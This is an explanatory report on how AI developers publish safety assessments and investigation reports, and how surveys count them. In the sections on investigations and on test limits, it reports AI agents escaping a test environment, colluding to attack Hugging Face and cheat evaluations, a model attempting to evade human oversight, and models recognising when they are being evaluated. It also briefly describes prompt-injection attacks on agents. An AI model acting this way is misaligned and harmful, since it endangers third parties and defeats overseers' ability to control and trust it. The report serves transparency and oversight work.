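# Safety disclosure by AI developers: what published assessments and internal investigations show

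## What counts as a published safety assessment

AI developers publish several kinds of document about the safety of their products. Some appear at or before a product's release and describe tests. Others appear after a product has caused harm or misbehaved, and describe the developer's internal investigation into why. These documents have similar names, which companies use loosely.

A safety assessment is a document that states how someone tested a particular AI product for harm and what they found. Much of the confusion about what counts as one comes from mixing up models and products. A model is the trained program that takes in text or images and generates a reply; Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT are families of models. A product is what a person uses, such as a chatbot or a tutoring app, and the company behind it often rents the model from someone else. An agent is a product that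 plans and takes actions with tools such as a web browser. A model by itself counts as a product when its developer sells access to it, but an assessment of it doesn't cover other products built on it.

### Kinds of document

| Document | Author | When it appears | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developer | Independently of any release | General policy on testing for and managing serious risks; no results for a given product |
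| Model card | Developer | With a model | Intended uses, test results and limits, in brief |
| System card | Developer | With a model or product | A longer safety and evaluation report |
| Risk report | Developer | Every few months | Overall risk from all the developer's models, and the precautions in force |
| Third-party evaluation | Outside testers or investigators | Before or after release | Their own tests, or their review of the developer's evidence |
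| SOC 2 report | Accounting firm | After an examination of the company | Controls that protect customer data |
| Investigation report | Developer, outsiders or both | After an incident | What happened, why, and what the developer changed |

Safety frameworks are the most general of these. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted a framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with a published framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A later edition puts capability thresholds first among the shared components. These are points at which a model's skill in some field would pose a severe risk and require new precautions. Companies often rewrite these policies, and METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023.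 A framework describes what a company intends to test for, but not how any product performed.

The model card, an older format, comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany every released model. The team was reacting to cases such as commercial face recognition that failed on darker-skinned women, where the errors were discovered only after people had started using the software. The template has nine sections, which include the model's version and intended uses, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Developers using it report results by group, such as age or skin type, as well as overall. They also list out-of-scope uses, an idea the team took from warning labels on food and toys.

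System cards grew out of a complaint that model cards cover only the model. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare a model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. They credit Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product. Meta's 22 cards explain to ordinary users how systems such as the Facebook and Instagram feeds rank what people see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for long technical reports that mostly concern a new model. Microsoft publishes similar material as "transparency notes", and Google relies mainly on model cards. A document's title therefore doesn't reliably show whether anyone tested the finished product.

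Anthropic also publishes risk reports. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a system card accompanies each model release, while a risk report covers all the company's models at one date and explains how their abilities, the threats and the precautions relate to each other. The August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and a new one follows every three to six months. These reports can expose problems in how a company operates, such as the eleven-month gap that The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted from the August report, in the filters meant to stop a model helping anyone build a biological weapon.

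In a third-party evaluation, people outside the developer run the tests or check the developer's reasoning, usually on terms the developer has agreed to. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines part of an Anthropic risk report. The reviewers drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark wherever their conclusions relied on evidence the public cannot see. Developers also include outside testing in their own documents, where they summarise the results themselves.

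SOC 2 is a framework for reporting on a service company's controls over customer data, not on the safety of its products. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants developed it, and the University of Virginia's summary lists the areas it covers as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The process ends in an accountant's examination report, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, although people call it a certificate. The company shares the report with customers and prospective customers. The accountant does not test a chatbot's replies for harm, so a company could pass even if its chatbot gives dangerous advice to a distressed teenager.

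### Why a model's assessment does not cover the product

Suppose a small company builds a homework helper for children aged 11 to 14 on Claude Fable 5.1. It writes its own instructions for the model, adds web search, lets pupils upload photos of worksheets, and stores a memory of each pupil's past sessions. Its safety page links to Anthropic's system card, which is more than 200 pages long. The card is good evidence about the model, but Anthropic has not tested the homework helper.

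Anthropic's results for the same model varied with the set-up it tested. It ran the model through the API, the channream other companies' software uses to reach the model, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything). It also ran the model on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, with a near-final version of that product's system prompt. On single harmful requests, the model gave harmless replies 94.67% of the time through the API and 99.53% on claude.ai. In longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour appropriate throughout in 60% of conversations through the API and 94% on claude.ai. The margins of error for those two figures are wide, at 14 and 7 points, but the gap between the figures is larger than both margins combined. On single messages about self-harm, the two set-ups were less than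 a point apart, so a developer who tested only single messages would have missed the problem in longer conversations.

Neither figure applies to the helper, because it has its own instructions. Its true rate could be near 60%, near 94% or somewhere else. Anthropic left its extra production safeguards out of both runs, and these would catch some of the failures. The better figures also describe a product for adults, since claude.ai is open only to users aged 18 or over. Anthropic requires business customers that serve minors to apply additional safeguards, but a parent can't learn from Anthropic's card whether the helper's maker has done so.

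The added features bring their own risks. Anthropic's reviewers found the new model somewhat more willing than its predecessor to comment on a user's health from their body shape in a photograph, though claude.ai's system prompt reduced this. A 13-year-old who can upload a worksheet can also upload such a photograph. Reviewers also found that the model sometimes loosened a limit it had already set as a conversation went on, and memory that carries over between sessions could in effect make the conversation much longer. Web search exposes the model to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page for the model to follow. Security researchers hijacked a browser agent this way in 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Leon Staufer, who led that study, argues that safety-critical behaviour emerges from an agent's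 planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the underlying model.

### Five tests for a meaningful document

Other industries have worked on this problem for longer. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) borrows principles from financial and sustainability reporting, such as comparability, timeliness and accuracy, and adds that a report should help a specific reader make a decision. These principles can be reduced to five tests for a parent, school or business choosing an AI product.

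1. The document concerns this product and this version. Names can mislead here: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards. Versions also go stale quickly. Anthropic released the successor on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after the 5.1 card, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) records. If the homework helper's maker switched models that day, its link would lead to a document about software its pupils no longer use.

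2. It gives both the method and the result. "We test extensively for safety" fails. Anthropic's figure for single harmful requests passes, because the card explains that the prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, defines a harmless reply and gives a margin of error.

3. It appears by launch, when people decide whether to use the product. Later corrections do no harm if the developer dates them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and a changelog of 11 June lists the repairs, including figures in three sections that had carried the name Mythos where they should have said Fable.

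4. An outsider can check it. Either the developer publishes enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, or it gives an independent party real access and lets that party publish. Few results of any kind meet the first condition. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published test results, on capability as well as safety, and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the wording of the prompt. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with.

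5. It explains what decision followed. Before launching Fable 5.1, Anthropic's experts noticed the model implicitly validating self-harm as a way of coping. The company added instructions to claude.ai's system prompt and reported that these partly fixed the problem. A stronger document would also name, in advance, the result that would have stopped the release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decision that the November model fell short of its second biological-weapons threshold, but complained that readers cannot tell what higher score would have crossed it.

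An assessment can pass these tests more or less fully, particularly the fourth, and its length matters little. The homework helper's maker could do well with two pages in the style of Mitchell and colleagues. The two pages would name the helper's version and the underlying model, describe a few hundred simulated conversations with pupils of the right age, include the prompts and the failure rate, and list the features the maker held back as a result.

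### Adapting the tests to an investigation

An investigation report looks backwards, so the questions change. A reader wants to know the cause, the scale of the incident, what the developer changed, and who verified the account. (An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits; a near miss could have caused harm but did not.)

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the two reports that followed on 26 August, one of 37 pages from OpenAI and one of 91 pages from METR and Redwood Research, both independent groups. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time and computation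 to spend on it. The outside researchers counted 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, 700 of which later joined the attack. OpenAI's changes included closer monitoring of its agents' written reasoning and tighter isolation from the internet.

An assessment that gives figures should also state what they cover. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its own models and reported three incidents. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar asked which period, models and types of test those runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents. Without that information, readers can't tell whether there were three incidents in total or only three in the part Anthropic searched.

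Assessments also differ in how independently they were verified, and knowing the terms of an outside review helps readers judge how much to rely on it. OpenAI (2026) had its Safety and Security Committee oversee its review and brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of events. METR and Redwood worked independently, though within limits. According to their summary in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on one week in July. METR and Redwood took no payment for the report, but they used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

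### Publication and reporting to a regulator

A document counts as published only if anyone can read it, so a developer can disclose a great deal without publishing anything. Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to tell a regulator, the public or both, and a report that goes only to a regulator may stay confidential. Voluntary disclosure is publication that no law requires.

Developers can have good reasons to keep parts of an assessment confidential. When Anthropic (2025) released a pilot risk report, it removed text that would have made misuse easier or revealed commercially sensitive information. It showed the full version to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate. A regulator could also receive the full version, but that wouldn't help a parent assessing the homework helper or a researcher who wants to repeat a test. People harmed by an incident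 may need to be told long before a public report is ready. In a letter to Anthropic, Casar asked whether the company had disclosed certain events to any government body, any affected party or the public.

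## How many AI products have a published assessment

Nobody keeps a full list of AI products, so the share with a published safety assessment is unknown. Several research teams have instead counted documents for a sample, such as 30 well-known agents or the 500 most popular models on a download site. Their results range from about 1% to 75%, mostly because the teams use different counting rules. A team that accepts any mention of safety gets a much higher figure than one that requires test results for a specific model, published by its launch day.

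### Agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, is the most detailed count of finished products. They used language models to search for candidates, found 95 and kept 30. To qualify, an agent had to plan and act with little supervision, change things outside the chat window and handle many kinds of task. The public had to be able to use it without programming skills. The agent or its maker also had to be prominent, which could mean 10,000 searches or a company valued at $1 billion. Twelve of the 30 are chat products, five are browser agents and 13 automate office work.

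Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, and a second person reviewed every entry. They read public documents and tried out demos where they could, but ran no tests of their own. Their rule was to record information about the agent itself, not the model underneath.

They found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 agents they found no results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found nothing about third-party testing. Eight fields per agent concerned safety, and more than half of these (135 of 240) were empty. The office tools had the highest share of empty fields, at 66%, compared with 44% for the chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with an entry in all eight fields.

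Many of the same companies publish something about data security. All but five of the agents had a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2. HubSpot, which sells Breeze, a tool for building office agents, lists such standards and says that a security firm tried to break into the product, but doesn't describe the method or the findings. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works at the highest level of autonomy in the sample. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet.

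The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page narrows the sample to the 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy. Developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent for the same four, so the share rises from 13% to 31% only because the sample is smaller.

The figure of four is slightly uncertain. In a case study, the researchers describe ChatGPT Agent as one of only two systems with a card of its own. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is a model, and it isn't named among the 30 agents. The count is two, three or four out of 30, depending on how these points are settled, and it is small in each case.

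A bigger weakness is that few developers helped check the entries. Before publishing, the team gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% replied at all, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The entries therefore rest largely on what outsiders could find. "None found" may mean that the developer tested the agent but didn't publish the results, or that it never tested the agent.

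The sample also leans towards famous products, and it stops at 31 December 2025. One online directory lists more than 600 agents. The researchers excluded products built for a single field, such as homework helpers, and warn that smaller products may follow different patterns.

### Model releases

The lowest figures come from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. Its researchers reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. They found safety results that they could match to a specific model for 31 releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the study. Only nine releases, or 1.1% of the total, had such results at or before launch. The researchers found no safety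 disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably had some kind of disclosure, but no results that could be matched to the model.

The study period lowers the percentage because it begins two years before any company piloted a safety framework. A developer that started publishing results for every model this summer would still score badly. The percentage also depends on how variants are counted, because developers often release one model in several sizes. If each size is counted separately, a single report on the whole family may match only one of them or none. A yearly breakdown that groups variants together would better show what these companies do now.

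The timing of an assessment matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate even though it was withdrawn. An assessment published a month after such a launch can warn users but comes too late to inform the decision to release.

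The highest figure comes from *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376, or 75%, had safety-specific fields. That is about 20 times the share SemiAnalysis found, but the two teams looked for different things. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for safety-related keywords, using risk categories from a US government framework. For instance, they found terms about information security in 288 cards and about harmful bias in 183.

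A model card can contain a safety keyword without reporting any test results. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often contain only a general disclaimer that the model may generate harmful content, without saying how it was tested or where it failed. The 75% is best read as an upper limit on the share of cards with safety results, and the true share could be far lower.

In their study, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained, so users can't assume that a popular model is well documented. The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google had many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few.

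A small change in the counting rules can also change a result substantially. Chae and colleagues counted 106 models with a policy on acceptable use. They left out Alibaba's policy for Qwen because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models made up 96 of the 500, so including the policy would have raised the count to 202.

Grading how fully a document covers each topic is more informative than a yes-or-no search. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded topics in 100 Hugging Face model cards as detailed, only mentioned, or absent. About 65% of the cards touched on safety evaluation, often superficially, while more than 90% covered the model's architecture. The paper also found 947 different section names across the documents in the study, including 97 for usage information. Because headings vary, a search for a fixed set of terms will miss some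 material.

### The largest developers

Coverage is better for large companies' flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

These totals are a poor guide to safety assessments, because only five of the indicators concern the evaluation of risks. A company can earn as much credit for disclosing its water use. The five cover whether the developer:

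- names the risks it considered
- tests for them before release and publishes the results at release
- provides the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests
- names any outsiders who evaluated the model before deployment
- names any parties it contracted to evaluate the risks

Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose risk evaluations for their flagship models. The usual gaps are in the methods, outside involvement and the detail needed to repeat a test.

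The 17-point fall probably exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several stricter, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Some of the decline is real, since Wan and colleagues found companies that had stopped disclosing some information they used to share. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024, and the researchers compiled the information themselves for six of the 13 companies they scored, including Anthropic and xAI. The scores also describe models that are now well out of date. CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3 among the models assessed.

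Mamirov and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about xAI. They built an automated system that searched the web for documentation on 50 models and had three language models vote on how fully it covered each topic. This cost less than $3 in total. xAI scored about 80%, near the top alongside Microsoft and Anthropic.

Both results could be right. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of their marks to safety evaluation and critical risks, while Wan and colleagues spread theirs over training data, computing power, business use and other topics. The two studies may also have assessed different models, since Mamirov and colleagues examined documents for the later Grok 4.1. A clear weakness of their method is that they used language models to score how detailed a document was, not how good the tests were, so a long passage on jailbreaks could score well even if the testing behind it was weak.

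The breakdown by topic is more useful than the ranking. Tests for deceptive behaviour were worth up to four points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models, and the models lost 148 of them. On child safety, they lost 116 of a possible 200.

The most recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies from A+ to F on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered.

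| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | D- | D | No |
| Z.ai | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | D- | No |

The gap between the top three and the rest is wide, and it doesn't follow national borders, since the lower group includes both Mistral, which is French, and xAI, which is American. The grades are expert judgements about practice, and an F doesn't mean that a company has published nothing. The risk assessment grade also covers the quality of the tests, outside review and rewards for people who report flaws. Alibaba got an F in risk assessment, even though the institute credits it with being more transparent than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.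 The experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how a particular document affected a grade.

Disclosure varies even more between individual releases than the grades suggest. Anthropic published a long card for Claude Fable 5.1, but when DeepSeek released V3.2, Transformer could not establish whether the company had done any safety testing. Transformer wrote that the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but argued that developers need to test anyway, because otherwise they won't notice when a model becomes dangerous.

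### Testing that a count misses

A product with no published assessment may still have been tested, and sometimes the public can't see whose model did badly. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the institute's tests have found serious risks in Chinese models, but it anonymised most of the results. Those results are of little use to someone choosing between the models, and a researcher looking for results by model would have to leave them out.

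Companies may also tell governments or business partners what they don't tell the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, a review of how 13 organisations document their models' effects after release, warns that developers increasingly share information privately. It attributes this partly to voluntary commitments and recent laws that focus on private disclosure. If so, the number of public documents could fall even as regulators learn more.

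Other public assessments come from third parties. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, published a 21-page assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. According to the assessment, Z.ai had reported no results of its own on agent security benchmarks. CAISI's testers hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, tried 31 publicly known attacks, and measured how often the best of them hijacked the model. Someone who counted only Z.ai's documents would miss this assessment.

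Document counts also don't reflect quality unless researchers grade what they find, because a one-line score and a 200-page report each add one to the total. Documents that cover several releases can be counted in more than one way. For example, a researcher could defensibly record the shared card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one assessed model, two assessed products, or one card for two releases.

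### Releases, products and companies

Much of the disagreement between surveys arises because some assess companies and others assess individual products. The Stanford index, which scores companies on openness, ranked IBM first in 2025 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, second. IBM's score is the highest in the index's history. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents, including one from each of these companies, and only four had their own system cards. The IBM and Writer agents, like most of the others, did not.

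OpenAI makes five of the 30 agents and has published agent-specific cards for two of them. A survey of companies would correctly record OpenAI as publishing assessments, but a customer using one of the other three agents has only documents about the underlying model or the company's general policies.

The share of agents with a published assessment is highest when assessments of the underlying model count. Most of the 30 leading agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose makers publish long safety reports, so most could fairly be described as built on an assessed model. Only four have an assessment that covers their own tools, memory and instructions.

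Counting by release gives the most weight to companies that release the most models. SemiAnalysis's 31 results could all have come from one company, or each of the nine companies could have published at least one. In the second case, 100% of companies would have a published result, but the share of releases with one would still be 3.6%.

The 13% figure doesn't account for how many people use each product. The four agent-specific cards all come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose products are among the most widely used, so the share of people using an agent with its own card could be well above 13%. Most of the smaller products have no such card.

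## What a reader can conclude from the assessments that exist

A reader can usually conclude from a published assessment only that a particular version of a model, in a particular set-up, failed at roughly a certain rate on tests its developer chose. Deciding that the model is safe enough to release takes a further judgement, which readers can rarely check.

### From a test to a release decision

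Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the model behaved appropriately throughout 94% of long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm on claude.ai. The table shows the steps from the test behind that claim to the release.

| Step | What Anthropic did | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Choose scenarios | Simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm | Little, without knowing how real users raise these subjects |
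| Set up the model | Used a near-final claude.ai system prompt and left out extra production safeguards | Most of it, because Anthropic states both facts |
| Grade the conversations | Judged whether the model behaved appropriately throughout | Little, because Anthropic both set the standard and applied it |
| Calculate the result | Reported 94%, give or take 7 points | The arithmetic |
| Decide | Added instructions about self-harm to the system prompt and released the model | That the release happened, but not why the result was good enough |

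The same test gave a pass rate of 60% through the API, give or take 14 points. If the reported margins are the usual 95% ones, both results are consistent with about 50 conversations per set-up, with 47 passes on claude.ai and 30 through the API. A test of that size is enough to show that the set-up mattered, but it leaves the failure rate on claude.ai very uncertain. With three failures in 50, the exact 95% interval for that rate is about 1% to 17%.

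The percentage also doesn't show how bad the failures were. Three failures could be three replies that didn't suggest a helpline, or they could include one that encouraged self-harm. A reader would need the conversations, or at least a breakdown by severity, to judge whether Anthropic was right to go ahead.

Claims about catastrophic risk depend even more on judgement. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research. The model had scored so well on the relevant tests that those tests could no longer rule much out. According to METR's updated review, Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

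Survey results are hard to interpret when readers cannot see the survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises a productivity figure in one of Anthropic's system cards on these grounds. Readers could not tell what the staff had been asked or how long they had spent answering, though either detail would have fitted in a sentence.

### What a clean result proves

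If a tester runs 300 independent conversations and sees no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, 300 conversations in a row would be free of failures only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a million conversations a day, a 1% limit still allows up to 10,000 failures a day.

Finding no failures in 300 trials puts an upper limit on a product's failure rate, and the true rate could be zero. But a product that fails regularly would often get the same result. If a product used a million times a day failed once in every 1,000 uses, it would fail about 1,000 times a day and still have a 74% chance of showing no failures in 300 trials.

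A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of clean trials.

| Clean independent trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

This works only if the trials are independent. A tester who runs 30 prompts ten times each also has 300 results, but if the model gives much the same answer every time, there are effectively only 30 trials, and the ceiling is about 9.5%.

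A test result applies only to conversations of the kind tested. If a service handles a million conversations a day and one in 1,000 concerns self-harm, there are 1,000 such conversations a day. A self-harm test with no failures in 300 conversations is still consistent with a 1% failure rate, or ten failures a day. Readers can't make this estimate when developers publish a failure rate without saying how often the situation arises.

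### When tests differ from real use

Even the 1% ceiling applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. If the testers wrote short, explicit requests and real users drop hints over an hour, the test provides almost no evidence about those users, and running more short requests would not help. The Fable 5.1 results showed that single-message tests can miss a problem that appears in long conversations.

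Pre-deployment tests of agents can also miss failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model trained to work on long tasks. The staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to write new tests. Neither OpenAI nor an outside reader could have told from the original results what the tests had left out.

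One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations, with privacy protections, using a model it has not yet released. OpenAI found that this improved its estimates of how often the model would misbehave after launch. For coding agents, it simulates the tools so that the model can't damage a live system. The method can't cover everything, because people use a more capable model for things they never tried with the old one.

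Models can also recognise a test and may behave differently in it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### Selective and incomplete results

Developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's system cards lack many of the things in Anthropic's. To an outside reader, a missing result could mean that OpenAI didn't run the test, found the result uninteresting, or didn't like it. A developer could also run several versions of a test and publish only the best score without stating anything false.

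Developers tend to give less detail than outsiders who run the same test. Reuel and colleagues compared cases where both had reported a result for the same model. The outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields needed to reproduce the result, and the developers had filled in none. This matters because, where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

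Readers also need something to compare a score with. A score of 94% on conversations about self-harm is easier to judge if they know how the previous model and a rival's model did, and how often a trained helpline volunteer would meet the same standard. A minimum score named in advance would help even more.

Finally, a developer may have trained its model on examples that resemble a safety benchmark, which will raise the score whether or not the model behaves any better elsewhere. Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests away from the people who do the training, and they should report that they have done so. Cheating by the model also makes scores harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A reader who saw only the final number would not know that a different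 rule could have changed it substantially.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are mostly too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. The argument covers only the risk that humans lose control of powerful AI systems. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. No company has made public claims that cover all the important questions.

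Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and that companies and outside investigators should first produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that investigators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they can't easily discuss in private for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they have less to gain than company staff from moving fast. People could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

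In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but few readers would have inferred a figure as close to two as 1.97.

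Publishing everything isn't realistic, as Cotra accepts, because companies have trade secrets and investigators have limited time. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack had an appendix on its methods but left out the prompts and code.

### What current cards are good for

An opposing argument is that the existing documents already tell readers a good deal, partly because they contain admissions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that the model still sometimes attempts to evade human oversight, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. A company has little reason to invent a failure like that, so readers can be fairly confident that the behaviour exists, even if they are unsure how often it happens.

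Comparisons between versions are also more reliable than single scores. A flaw such as being too easy affects both models' scores, so the difference between them may still reflect a real change in behavior. Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 was more willing than its predecessor to comment on a user's health from a photograph is useful even to a reader who doubts the exact rates. The comparison is unreliable if the developer trained the newer model on something close to the test, or if the newer model is better at recognizing when it is being tested.

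Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read other companies' system cards and risk reports to learn how they handle training and monitoring. This suggests the current documents are useful, although Cotra adds that they generally lack the detail that would make them most useful. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, though the reviewers had seen an unredacted version.

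Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different claims. "The model behaved appropriately in 94% of these conversations" is precise, and someone with the same conversations and grading rules could check it. Cotra has in mind claims like "The risk of catastrophe is very low", which the current documents fall well short of supporting. A system card is useful to a business choosing between two versions of a chatbot, but a reader can't use it to determine whether a company could lose control of its models.

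### Proposed reporting standards

Developers could close some of these gaps with little effort if they agreed on what to report. Under STREAM, a standard proposed in 2025, they would state what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result informed their decisions. The standard initially covered tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

Evaluation Cards, a system that Reuel and colleagues built, collects public results from different places and traces each score to the exact measurement behind it. For example, GPT-5's headline score of 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH is its accuracy on the advanced problems in one version of the benchmark. The system also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, results that only one party has reported, and scores that can't fairly be compared. It has separate views for researchers and policy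 readers.

Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers to decide what a good report should contain. Their system for checking documentation excludes decisions that developers rarely publish, such as what they committed to before running a test and what they changed halfway through. A reader would need those details to detect selective reporting, but Reuel and colleagues left them out because asking evaluators to fill in extra forms had held back earlier proposals. Even without those details, the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the system checks for.

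For the self-harm claim, Evaluation Cards would help a reader understand the set-up and the result. STREAM's approach would also cover the decision, if developers extended it beyond weapons. Neither would show whether Anthropic graded the conversations well, because checking that requires access to the conversations.

### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators can examine steps in an assessment that the public can't. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic for more evidence, in writing and in conversation, and Anthropic revised its report during the review. Readers of the final version therefore benefited from METR's questions.

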